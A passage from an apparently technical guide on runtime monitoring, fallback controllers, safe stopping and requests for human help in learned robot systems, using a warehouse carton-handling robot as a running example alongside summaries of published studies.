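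| The item is a closed carton | The program for handling cartons | Before the lift, skip the item; after it, lower the item and call a person |
| The shelf is where the map puts it | The map | Measure the shelf again and replan; back out along the path the arm has just taken |
| The camera images are current | Anything that camera would have to confirm | Stop and hold; retrace the last movement using the joint sensors if the lidar detects nobody nearby |
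| The camera has not shifted | Positions measured with that camera | Recalibrate, or use a camera on another bracket; otherwise stop picking |
| The carton's base will hold | The load staying in one piece | Lower it slowly onto the nearest clear surface; never hold it over a person |

Even stopping relies on assumptions. Zhong and colleagues treat braking as always available because engineers have checked it in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. But their guarantee excludes sensor blind spots, soft obstacles and loads missing from the robot's model, so it would not cover a 7 kg carton that the warehouse's records list at 4 kg.

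Many monitors for learned policies detect that something is wrong but not which assumption failed. The robot then has to use the response that relies on the fewest assumptions. For the carton robot, that usually means braking gently and checking for people with a safety scanner that shares no hardware with the policy's cameras.

### The time budget

The robot has to finish its response before the situation becomes unrecoverable:

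time to sense + time to judge + time to decide + time to brake < time remaining

For a moving arm, this sum is easier to do in distance. Suppose the gripper is moving at 1 m/s and its load will be over the aisle after another 80 cm. The newest image is 0.1 seconds old, the monitor takes 0.55 seconds to evaluate it, as Robometer does, and choosing a response takes 0.05 seconds. The gripper travels 70 cm before it starts to brake, including 55 cm during the evaluation. Braking takes another 20 cm, so the load ends up 10 cm over the aisle.

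If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s until the verdict arrives, it travels 35 cm before braking and only 5 cm while braking, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. It stops with 40 cm to spare.

A monitor's AUROC does not account for this deadline. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in safety if one raises its alarm too late for a safe intervention.

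The budget should use the longest plausible delay, because some delays can be much longer than the average. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a mobile robot took 20 seconds on average to classify an anomaly, with a range of 6 to 51 seconds. The slower classifications typically arrived after the robot had acted. Even so, 73% of the people surveyed agreed that the detection made them feel safer, so users' confidence is a poor test of whether a monitor is fast enough.

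The robot may also have less time when two things go wrong together. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) compared 4,000 paired runs of a simulated robot. A delay in the policy's calculations was nearly harmless when the camera kept its training viewpoint, but became a major cause of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint shifted. The study covers one policy and one set of tasks, but a carton robot with a knocked camera and a slow computer should probably slow down more than either problem alone requires.

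A robot can meet the time limit by separating fast reactions from slow planning. Rizwan did this for a medicine-delivery robot in *Enhancing robot autonomy*. The safety monitor slowed, stopped or reversed the robot within 0.34 to 0.88 seconds, while a slower planner looked for another route. The planner found a longer route at one hazard and no alternative at another, but by then the robot had stopped and backed away.

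### Simplex and SOTER

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard way to switch between a capable controller and a safe one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the architecture was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture has three parts. The *advanced controller* does the job well but has not been proven safe. The *safe controller* is simpler and usually slower, and engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe. The *decision module* chooses which one controls the robot.

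Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *SOTER*, turned this into a programming framework for robots and added a provably safe way to switch back. It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller runs the robot.
2. Every Δ seconds, the decision module reads the robot's state and works out every state the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands it received.
3. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over.
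4. The safe controller brings the robot into a smaller, "safer" region.
5. Once the robot is in that region, the advanced controller takes over again.

The module looks 2Δ ahead because it may not check again for Δ seconds, and the safe controller may then take up to another Δ to start. Desai and colleagues define the safer region so that no command could take the robot from that region to an unsafe state within 2Δ. This prevents the robot from switching back and forth between controllers at every check, much as hysteresis does for an alarm.

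A state counts as "safe" only if the safe controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely from there. For the carton robot, this means the gripper must be outside the aisle and able to brake before reaching it. At 1 m/s, the gripper needs 20 cm to brake. If Δ is 0.1 seconds, it can travel another 20 cm in 2Δ, so the safe controller has to take control when the gripper is 40 cm from the aisle. If Δ is 0.5 seconds, that distance grows to 1.2 m, and the advanced controller would hardly ever be in control.

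The proof depends only on which commands the advanced controller can issue, not on how it chooses them, so the controller could be a learned policy that nobody fully understands.

In one test, a simulated drone flew between four points. With the advanced controller alone, the flight took 10 seconds, but the drone could collide with obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER. Desai and colleagues also protected the drone against a flat battery. The safe controller lands the drone if the highest possible power use over the next 2Δ would leave too little charge for a landing. The advanced controller takes over again only when the charge is above 85%.

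On 109 occasions in 104 hours of simulated flight, a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. The proof assumed that each program would run on schedule, which the operating system did not ensure, so a fallback evidently needs its own list of operating assumptions. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet such deadlines, would prevent these crashes.

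A single safe controller can also make the robot too cautious, because it has to take over before the robot leaves the region that controller can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that chooses among several prepared safe controllers according to the situation, which gives the advanced controller more room to operate. The robot remained safe under injected faults and when the advanced controller was a policy trained by imitation.

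SOTER's guarantee depends on a roughly correct estimate of the robot's position. If the estimate is wrong, the decision module may switch too late, and the safe controller may steer into a wall. Desai and colleagues also assumed that there was no wind and that every obstacle was fixed and known in advance.

### Keeping a way out

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a fallback for robots that lose their vision. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, in which a robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version makes two plans each time:

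1. The normal plan continues the task, using the position estimated from camera images.
2. The fallback plan brings the robot into a *recovery region* within a fixed number of steps. It can use only measurements that remain reliable when vision fails.
3. Both plans must begin with the same action. The robot carries out that action and plans again.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback plan it made one step earlier, before the alarm.

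A recovery region R is a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without its cameras. Formally, there must be a rule π such that

f(x, π(y), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every expected disturbance w

where x is the robot's state, y the measurements it can still trust, w a disturbance such as wind, and f the physics that determines the next state. For a drone, R might contain every state in which it has landed away from a road, with the rule "keep the motors off".

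In one simulation, a drone with failing vision was trying to land. The fallback took it up into open air, while a planner without a fallback crashed it. In another, the drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road, with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down before the strip and crossed only after finding a plan to land safely on the far side. A planner that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the strip. Both simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection.

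The researchers tested both together with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. The fallback was to brake to a stop, using only the aircraft's measured speed. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. False alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit on missed vision faults. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed.

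However, the method assumes that the trusted measurements are always correct, and it has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

For the carton robot, the aisle corresponds to the road, and the shelf and conveyor are the recovery regions on either side. The robot should carry a carton across only if, at every point, it can put the carton down on one side or the other without passing it over anyone. If the aisle is wide, this may require a small tray on the robot's own base.

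### Leaving time for a slow judge

The fallback-safe planner begins its retreat as soon as an alarm sounds, even if the cause is harmless. A language model can judge whether the unusual object matters and which retreat is best, but the robot keeps moving while it waits for the answer.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines fast detection with slow judgement. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers. AESOP compares this list with those from normal operation and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. A larger language model then decides whether the robot should continue or go to one of several recovery regions, such as a field or a car park.

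Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path that keeps these options open. The planner computes a route to each recovery region that was reachable when the alarm sounded, and all the routes must share the same first K steps:

uᵢ(t), …, uᵢ(t+K) = uⱼ(t), …, uⱼ(t+K) for every pair of routes i and j

Here u is the command to the motors, and K is the longest time the language model may take. The drone usually slows down during this shared stretch, because at full speed it would soon be too late to turn towards one of the regions. If the anomaly is harmless, the drone resumes its task.

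In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the recovery region that the language model had chosen. The earlier fallback-safe planner, which did not account for the time the model takes to answer, reached it in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that looked for a route only after the danger was confirmed reached it in 15%. The drone flew at about 2.5 m/s on average, and the simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer.

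The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the language model chose well. In a separate test using scenes described in text, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

The researchers also ran AESOP on a real drone that had to land on a red box. The detector and the small model together took about 0.05 seconds per image. When another drone was already on the red box, the drone landed on a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. A keyboard on the ground set off the detector, but the language model correctly classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

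On this hardware, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, but the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds. The guarantee no longer holds if the answer takes longer than K, and the researchers left how to handle that case for future work. A robot builder should set a default action for late answers, such as putting the carton back on the shelf.

AESOP's fast detector works best when words can describe the problem. When Beddow and colleagues tried it on their crane, it performed poorly on the raw joint measurements, so they converted the joints' speeds into phrases such as "very slow" and "moderate" before passing them to the language model.

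### Preparing the response in advance

AESOP needs people to define the recovery regions beforehand. It also does not check the route to them for dangers that require understanding the scene, such as a roof on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning before an alarm. Engineers supply general descriptions such as "empty flat roofs", and a vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image. A language model lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The robot stores the results and updates them occasionally during normal operation.

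| Step | Average time on the test drone | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | 5.8 s | Before an alarm |
| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | Before an alarm |
| Calibrate the danger check | 3.9 or 5.4 s, depending on the model | Before an alarm |
| Check a place for these dangers | 0.011 s | After an alarm |
| Plan a safe route | 1.28 s | After an alarm |

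The danger check compares a written description of each place with the listed dangers. It raises an alarm only if the description is closer to a danger than descriptions of safe scenes usually are. On data from a legged robot in a room under construction, it could therefore accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one.

With the best language model for each data set, this check had a balanced accuracy of 97% for boats, 90% for road vehicles and 90% for the legged robot. But a different model was best for each data set, and two others reached only 73% and 66% on the legged robot's data. A builder has to choose a model before knowing which will do best, so the first three figures are somewhat optimistic.

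In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. It failed in the rest because every roof had something dangerous on it. A version of AESOP adapted for this test planned routes too close to fire engines and a rooftop party. A system that avoided all detected objects often found no route.

FORTRESS still takes over a second to plan a route, so the robot needs something safe to do in the meantime. The carton robot's gripper would travel 1.28 m in that time at full speed. FORTRESS also requires fixed fallback destinations, and it does not cover recovery from a failure already in progress, such as a collision.

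Members of both teams helped to adapt these ideas for ships in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a draft international code that requires an autonomous ship to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator when it leaves its operational design domain. The operator must be able to take over immediately, but studies of inland vessels suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. To cover this delay, a vision-language model chooses one cautious manoeuvre. It either picks from a few short paths that the software has already checked for open water or keeps the ship where it is, and it can't change the voyage plan.

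The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in one run on the water. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. When a fire was nearby, the system chose actions that moved the vessel further away, which holding position would not have done.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe only if the robot, its load and the people nearby are safe once the robot has stopped. Four examples show what can go wrong.

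A *drone in flight* falls if it stops its motors. From 8.5 m, the height of the search drone described earlier, it would hit the ground after 1.3 seconds at almost 13 m/s. Hovering is a better way to stop, but it drains the battery and requires a reliable estimate of position, so the drone has to begin landing while it still has enough charge.

A walking humanoid spends part of each step off balance. If its joints lock while it is leaning 5 degrees past its foot, with its centre of mass 1 m up, it tips to 45 degrees in about a second. A safer response is to finish the step, put both feet down and lower the body before removing power. The robot can't do this if its balance sensors have failed.

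An *arm holding a load over a person* remains dangerous as long as the load is there. If the carton robot detects a weak base in this position, it should move the load sideways by the shortest clear route, slowly enough not to strain the cardboard, and then lower it. It can do this only if the lidar still shows where the person is. It is much safer never to carry a load over anyone.

A vehicle that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. Automated vehicles should try to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which the risk of a crash is as low as reasonably possible, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. But pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it in 2023.

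### The three stop categories

Engineers also have to decide what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- *Category 0* removes power from the motors immediately. Brakes or friction bring the machine to rest, and the software no longer controls its path.
- *Category 1* keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then removes it.
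- *Category 2* makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The carton robot could use category 2 when someone walks past, because it can hold its carton and continue once the aisle is clear. A separate safety function then has to check that the arm stays still, since the motors still have power and a software fault could restart them. Category 1 suits most faults that leave the motors controllable. Category 0 is for cases where the controller may be faulty, because categories 1 and 2 rely on the controller to slow the arm.

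Cutting power must not release the load. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold without power, but a suction gripper may drop a carton soon after its pump stops. The arm also needs brakes that engage when power is lost and can hold an overweight carton. The arm may still sag slightly before the brakes engage, which matters if someone's hand is underneath.

### Starting again

Rizwan groups safety responses partly by how they end. An *adaptive* response, such as slowing down, changes the robot's behaviour while the hazard lasts. In a *self-recovering* response, the robot finds another way to reach the goal. A *temporary* stop ends when its cause disappears, and a *terminal* stop is permanent, for example after a robot has toppled or a sensor has failed for good.

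Before resuming, the robot has to check its situation again, even if the alarm has cleared. Suppose it stopped because its camera images were out of date, and new images are now arriving. While it could not see, someone may have entered the aisle, moved the shelf or taken the carton from the gripper. The robot should therefore check for people, locate the shelf again, weigh whatever it is holding and make a new plan. *Towards Safe World Models* counts a recovery as complete only when the robot is back in both its required safe state and its required operating mode, so a robot still moving at reduced speed has not yet recovered.

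The cause of the stop should determine who may restart the robot. The robot can restart itself after a person has walked past, if the stop was category 2 and the safety scanner is working. An operator should inspect a dropped or unidentified load. Only a maintenance technician should clear a fault in the brakes or the safety scanner, because a restart could hide the fault until the next emergency.

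After an emergency stop, somebody has to reset the stop button by hand. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, does not allow this reset to restart the machine, so starting it takes a separate command. If a machine has a reset button for its safety system, the button should be outside the danger zone, with a clear view of the zone. Otherwise, someone could restart the carton robot while a colleague was picking up a fallen carton behind the shelf.

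Automatic retries need limits too. The robot arm in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* first waited four to five seconds, then moved by 2 cm, and finally returned to a pose from which its policy could start again. Waiting and moving slightly were usually not enough, but returning to the earlier pose worked significantly more often. Some alarms were false because the robot's own motion had blurred the images. A retry after a false alarm may succeed because nothing was wrong, so builders should count these cases separately.

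Retries can also hide a failed assumption. Suppose a knock to the carton robot's camera makes 40% of its grasps miss, and the robot may try each carton three times. If the misses are independent, it still picks up

1 − 0.4³ = 94%

of the cartons. A report that counts only delivered cartons would show a slightly bad shift, although the number of first attempts that missed had risen from about 20 to 400. The robot should record every attempt and apply the cumulative-sum test to the first ones, which would reveal the change within a few picks.

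The robot should also change something before each retry. After one miss, it can take a new image. After two, it should check the camera against its fixed marker before reaching again. If the marker is in the right place, the robot has no explanation for the misses, and it should leave the carton and call a person.

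## Asking a person for help

A call for help works only if somebody answers correctly and in time. The carton robot's designers therefore have to decide when and whom it should ask, what the message should contain, and what the robot should do until the reply arrives.

The helper, like a fallback, must not depend on whatever has failed. If the robot's camera images have frozen, a remote operator sees the same frozen images, so the robot should ask someone in the warehouse. If the cameras are working, a remote operator can easily tell the robot which of two cartons an order refers to.

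### When more than one step seems right

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to turn written instructions into plans. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
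2. The model chooses among the five letters, and the software records the probability it gives to each. Comparing whole sentences would work badly because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
3. The software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. The value of q comes from conformal calibration on 400 scenarios in which people have marked the right option.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option, supplies a missing one or stops the robot.

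Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. Someone tells the carton robot to fetch the small carton, and there are two on the shelf. The model gives the left one 0.52 and the right one 0.41, so both remain and the robot asks which one to fetch. If there were only one small carton on the shelf, the model might give it 0.93, and the robot would fetch it without asking.

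The engineers choose ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong plans. If new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios and the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan in at least 1 − ε of cases. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that this held for their particular calibration set. With 400 calibration scenarios, keeping wrong plans to 15% at that level of confidence requires calibrating with ε set to about 11%.

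For a task with several steps, each calibration example's score comes from its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability, so the bound covers the whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model for this kind of planner, uses the same rule.

In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model knew only some of them. The system planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. Without help, it planned correctly in 41%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method adjusted to reach the same success rate. Across all the experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives. For the robot tests, these reductions are in percentage points.

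The arm still asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, but a carton robot that asked this often would need a person beside it all day.

With a weaker language model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot asks for help more often. In another test, a mobile robot in a kitchen asked in 67% of scenarios with Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, the planner would have asked in 86% and produced about the same share of correct plans.

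### When the plan fails or the answer is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of scenarios, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out the plan. The method also assumes that the description of the scene is correct. If the description lists two cartons taped together as one, the language model may assign high confidence to lifting them.

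The person's mistakes also lower the guaranteed success rate. If the robot asks for help in 67% of scenarios and 5% of the answers are wrong, the rate falls from 85% to about 82%.

A person's wrong answer can undo a robot's correct decision. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

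Seven companies that run automated vehicles had assured a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt that assurance.

Treating the person's answer as one more piece of evidence would be safer than assuming it is correct. If the answer conflicts with the robot's own sensors and a mistake could hurt someone, the robot should stay where it is and ask a second person, if possible one with a different view of the scene. Two people looking at the same blurred image can easily misread it in the same way.

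### Fewer questions, and questions from other kinds of robots

Some later planners try to resolve the uncertainty before they involve a person. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, queries a second language model when the first leaves several options. It keeps only the options in both models' sets and asks a person if more than one remains. But if each set omits the right option in up to 5% of cases, the overlap can omit it in up to 10%, so engineers have to calibrate each model more strictly.

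*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams. Planning for a whole team at once quickly becomes impractical, because five robots that can each take ten actions have 100,000 joint choices. Instead, the robots choose one after another, each with its own set of options, so an operator can tell which robot is uncertain. When one is, the team first tries choosing in a different order, and the system asks a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. The system needed less help than a version that planned for the whole team together, especially with larger teams, but it still assumes that the robots carry out every action correctly.

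Robots that run on a learned policy can also ask for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model that outputs the robot's movements as a series of symbols, with a probability for each. A small network uses these probabilities to predict, at every step, whether the robot needs help.

Almost any robot does better with help, so a fair test of a method for choosing when to ask has to keep the amount of help constant. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares its method with a robot that asks equally often but at random moments. The method did better, so the timing of its requests mattered.

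### Learning when help is useful

People are not good at watching a robot and stepping in when necessary. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes a conversation system that a remote operator could take over. In pilot experiments, nearly half of the operators never took over, even when the conversation had obviously broken down. The researchers then added a message telling the operator when to take over.

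When a supervisor steps in also depends on their experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. The experienced operators, of whom there were only five, gave the robot more time to free itself.

In a follow-up study from the same group, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) teach the robot to ask when help is likely to work. They used records of 134 simulated episodes, including the interventions from the tunnel study. A neural network takes the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored and a map of nearby obstacles, and learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much after help. It also learns whether asking for help or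 carrying on has the higher long-term value.

That value comes from a system of points. Each time step earns 1 point if the robot explores new ground and −1 if it does not. When a person responds to a request and the explored area grows by Δ, the request earns

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

which lies between 6 and 11 points. If the help leads to no progress, the request loses a point. If nobody responds, it gains a point when the robot stays stuck and loses one when the robot frees itself, because then the request was unnecessary.

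For comparison, a fixed rule made the robot ask for help if it had moved less than 0.04 m in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

They first compared the two in simulation, modeling the helpers on the people in the tunnel study. With novice helpers, the robot explored 217 m² using the learned policy and 190 m² using the fixed rule. With expert helpers, it explored 232 and 199 m². The learned policy also increased the area explored per request, from 4.7 to 16.7 m² with novices and from 8.3 to 21.1 m² with experts.

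A much simpler rule achieved over half of the gain in area. It used the same two predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had the robot ask for help when expected progress was below 0.2 alone and above 0.2 with help. A small engineering team might reasonably start with this rule.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person completed three sessions of ten minutes:

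| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, as rated by the operator (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Time to recover after a request | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The differences between the two kinds of requests were statistically significant except for recovery time. Even the fixed rule reduced the workload compared with no requests, and participants said alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly. But more than a third of the learned policy's requests led to no useful help.

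Most participants were novices, so the evidence on experts comes only from the simulation, where the helpers responded immediately. The points also reward only exploration. A carton robot trained this way might stop reporting a certain danger after learning that people rarely manage to help with it. As with the cost rule for stops, the learned policy should therefore make only decisions that affect goods and time, and fixed rules should cover safety.

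### What a request should contain

A message such as "grasp error" leaves the person to work out everything else. A useful request contains what the robot assumed, what it observed, what it is doing now, the options and the time left. For the two taped cartons, it could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | One carton weighing 2 kg |
| Observation | 4 kg at the wrist, with the centre of mass 15 cm to the right of the grip; photograph attached |
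| Current state | Load back on the shelf, arm folded, nobody within 2 m |
| Options | Skip the order; send someone to separate the cartons; correct the recorded weight; none of these; cannot tell |
| Time left | No danger; the order is due in 20 minutes |

Including the assumption lets the person notice when the warehouse's record is wrong and the load is fine. The last option means that someone with a poor photograph doesn't have to guess.

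An experiment on roadworks supports offering ready-made options. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through a construction site within two minutes. Participants could choose among paths suggested by the software, place points on the road or draw a path with the mouse. At the standard zoom, getting one car through took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with points and ten with drawing. Participants preferred the suggested paths and found them the easiest to use, though they were less satisfied with them. They resolved the fewest requests by drawing. As the number of simultaneous requests rose, to a maximum of four, participants left cars waiting longer and missed more requests.

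A request can also include the robot's estimate of its chance of success. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this with 155 online participants, who could steer a simulated robot past craters themselves or let it drive. Before a task, the robot simulated the drive 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". A typical report was "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

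Participants lost the robot in a crater significantly less often when they received these reports than when they received none, and they abandoned more missions. The penalty was 3 points for abandoning a mission and 5 for failing, so abandoning made sense when the chance of failure was above 60%. The reports seem to have helped people recognise those cases.

Participants' stated trust in the robot hardly changed. In the trial with the Spot robot, too, the results differed significantly between the three kinds of session, but trust did not. Designers should therefore judge a request by the decisions people make after reading it rather than by how much they say they trust the robot. Conlon and colleagues did not compare different wordings, so it is unclear whether "bad confidence" works better or worse than "failed in 60 of 100 simulations".

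### How long an answer takes

A remote operator usually starts with no knowledge of the scene. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people videos of traffic. The participants' reconstructions of the layout stopped improving once the videos lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but judging relative speeds took 20 seconds or more. The review also reports that people need about 8 seconds to recognise hidden hazards and about 12 to feel safe taking over. A driver already in the car is much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

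The network adds a smaller delay. The companies that answered Senator Markey reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one reported a worst case of 500. At 300 milliseconds each way, the carton robot's gripper would travel 60 cm between the camera taking a picture and the operator's command arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly. Remote helpers should therefore choose goals or approve plans, and leave the steering and braking to the robot.

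When an accident is only seconds away, asking for help cannot prevent it, so the robot has to use its fallback first and ask afterwards.

### Waiting safely

The robot needs a safe state that it can maintain for as long as the answer may take. Stopping with a carton held over the aisle may be acceptable for ten seconds while someone walks past, but holding it there for twenty minutes blocks the aisle, drains the battery and might make the cardboard give way. The carton robot should put down its load, fold its arm and move out of the way before it waits for an answer.

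A request for help needs a time limit. Suppose the battery is at 25%, the robot needs 10% to reach its charger, and waiting uses 1% a minute. The robot can wait 15 minutes for an answer, then should drive to the charger and tell the operator that it has left.

The connection may also fail, so the operator's computer should confirm each request it receives. If no confirmation arrives, the robot can try another channel, such as a flashing light or the warehouse radio. Several vehicle companies told Senator Markey's office that if their cars cannot reach a remote helper in time, the cars try to enter a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping at the side of the road. The office points out that this works only if the car can get there without help.

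Late answers are dangerous too. An operator may approve a movement across an empty aisle, but the approval may arrive a minute later, when someone is standing there. Each request should have a number and an expiry time, and the robot should reject answers to expired requests. Before acting on a valid answer, it should check its assumptions again.

*FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for teams of robots that explore caves and tunnels where there is no network. One robot has to return to the operator within a set time, bringing maps and requests for help. Each request lists a location, the robot concerned, a priority and how long the operator will be needed. Other robots then line up as relays and maintain the connection until the job is done. In one test, two robots relayed video and commands while the operator steered a third to push open a door.

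### How many people it takes

Suppose a company runs 100 robots that handle cartons. Each robot asks for help once every two hours, and an operator takes three minutes to resolve each request. That makes 50 requests and 150 minutes of work every hour, which keeps 2.5 operators busy on average.

Three operators would still be too few, because requests arrive irregularly and queues build up. If requests arrive independently of each other and the time each one takes varies randomly around three minutes, standard queueing theory gives these waits:

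| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4.2 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 13% | 9 seconds |

With five operators, each is idle half the time. Cutting to three would save two salaries, but the average robot would then wait longer for a free operator than the operator takes to answer.

The calculation fails when requests have a common cause. If a supplier switches to glossy shrink-wrap overnight, every robot may start asking ten times as often. Five hundred requests an hour would keep 25 operators busy. Five operators can resolve only 100 an hour, so the queue grows until about 20 robots are working, five are getting help and 75 are waiting an average of 45 minutes. The queue stops growing only because waiting robots send no new requests. Robotaxis face the same problem when a power cut turns off a city's traffic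 lights, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

Software can group similar requests. If 40 robots report shiny cartons within five minutes, one operator can investigate for all of them. But a wrong answer would then reach all 40, so the operator should test any answer on one robot first.

Requests should go to the front of the queue if the robot's safe waiting time is about to run out or if the robot is blocking others. Each request should also gain priority as it waits, or minor ones may never get an answer during a busy shift.

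According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. If each request took three minutes, the agents could answer at most 1,400 an hour, or roughly one per car every two hours. Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo comes to this limit, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles ask for help.

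### Learning from the answers

Each intervention is also an example of what the robot should have done. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, use these examples to improve the policy and its monitor together:

1. In the first round, a person watches every run and takes over when something seems to be going wrong.
2. The software labels the moments just before each takeover as failures. The monitor can therefore learn what trouble looks like without the robot having to drop or break anything.
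3. In later rounds, the monitor simulates 200 possible continuations, each ten steps ahead. It calls a person if they look too unfamiliar, or if it has predicted failure in at least five of the last ten steps.
4. After each round, the researchers retrain the policy and the monitor on all the data collected so far.

In the third round, a real robot arm packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of runs, compared with 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system that also asks for help. It assembled gears successfully in 82.9% of runs, compared with 70% for ThriftyDAgger. Liu and colleagues report gains of 40% on real robots and 23% in simulation. The 40% is a relative gain, equivalent to an average of 24 percentage points across these two tasks.

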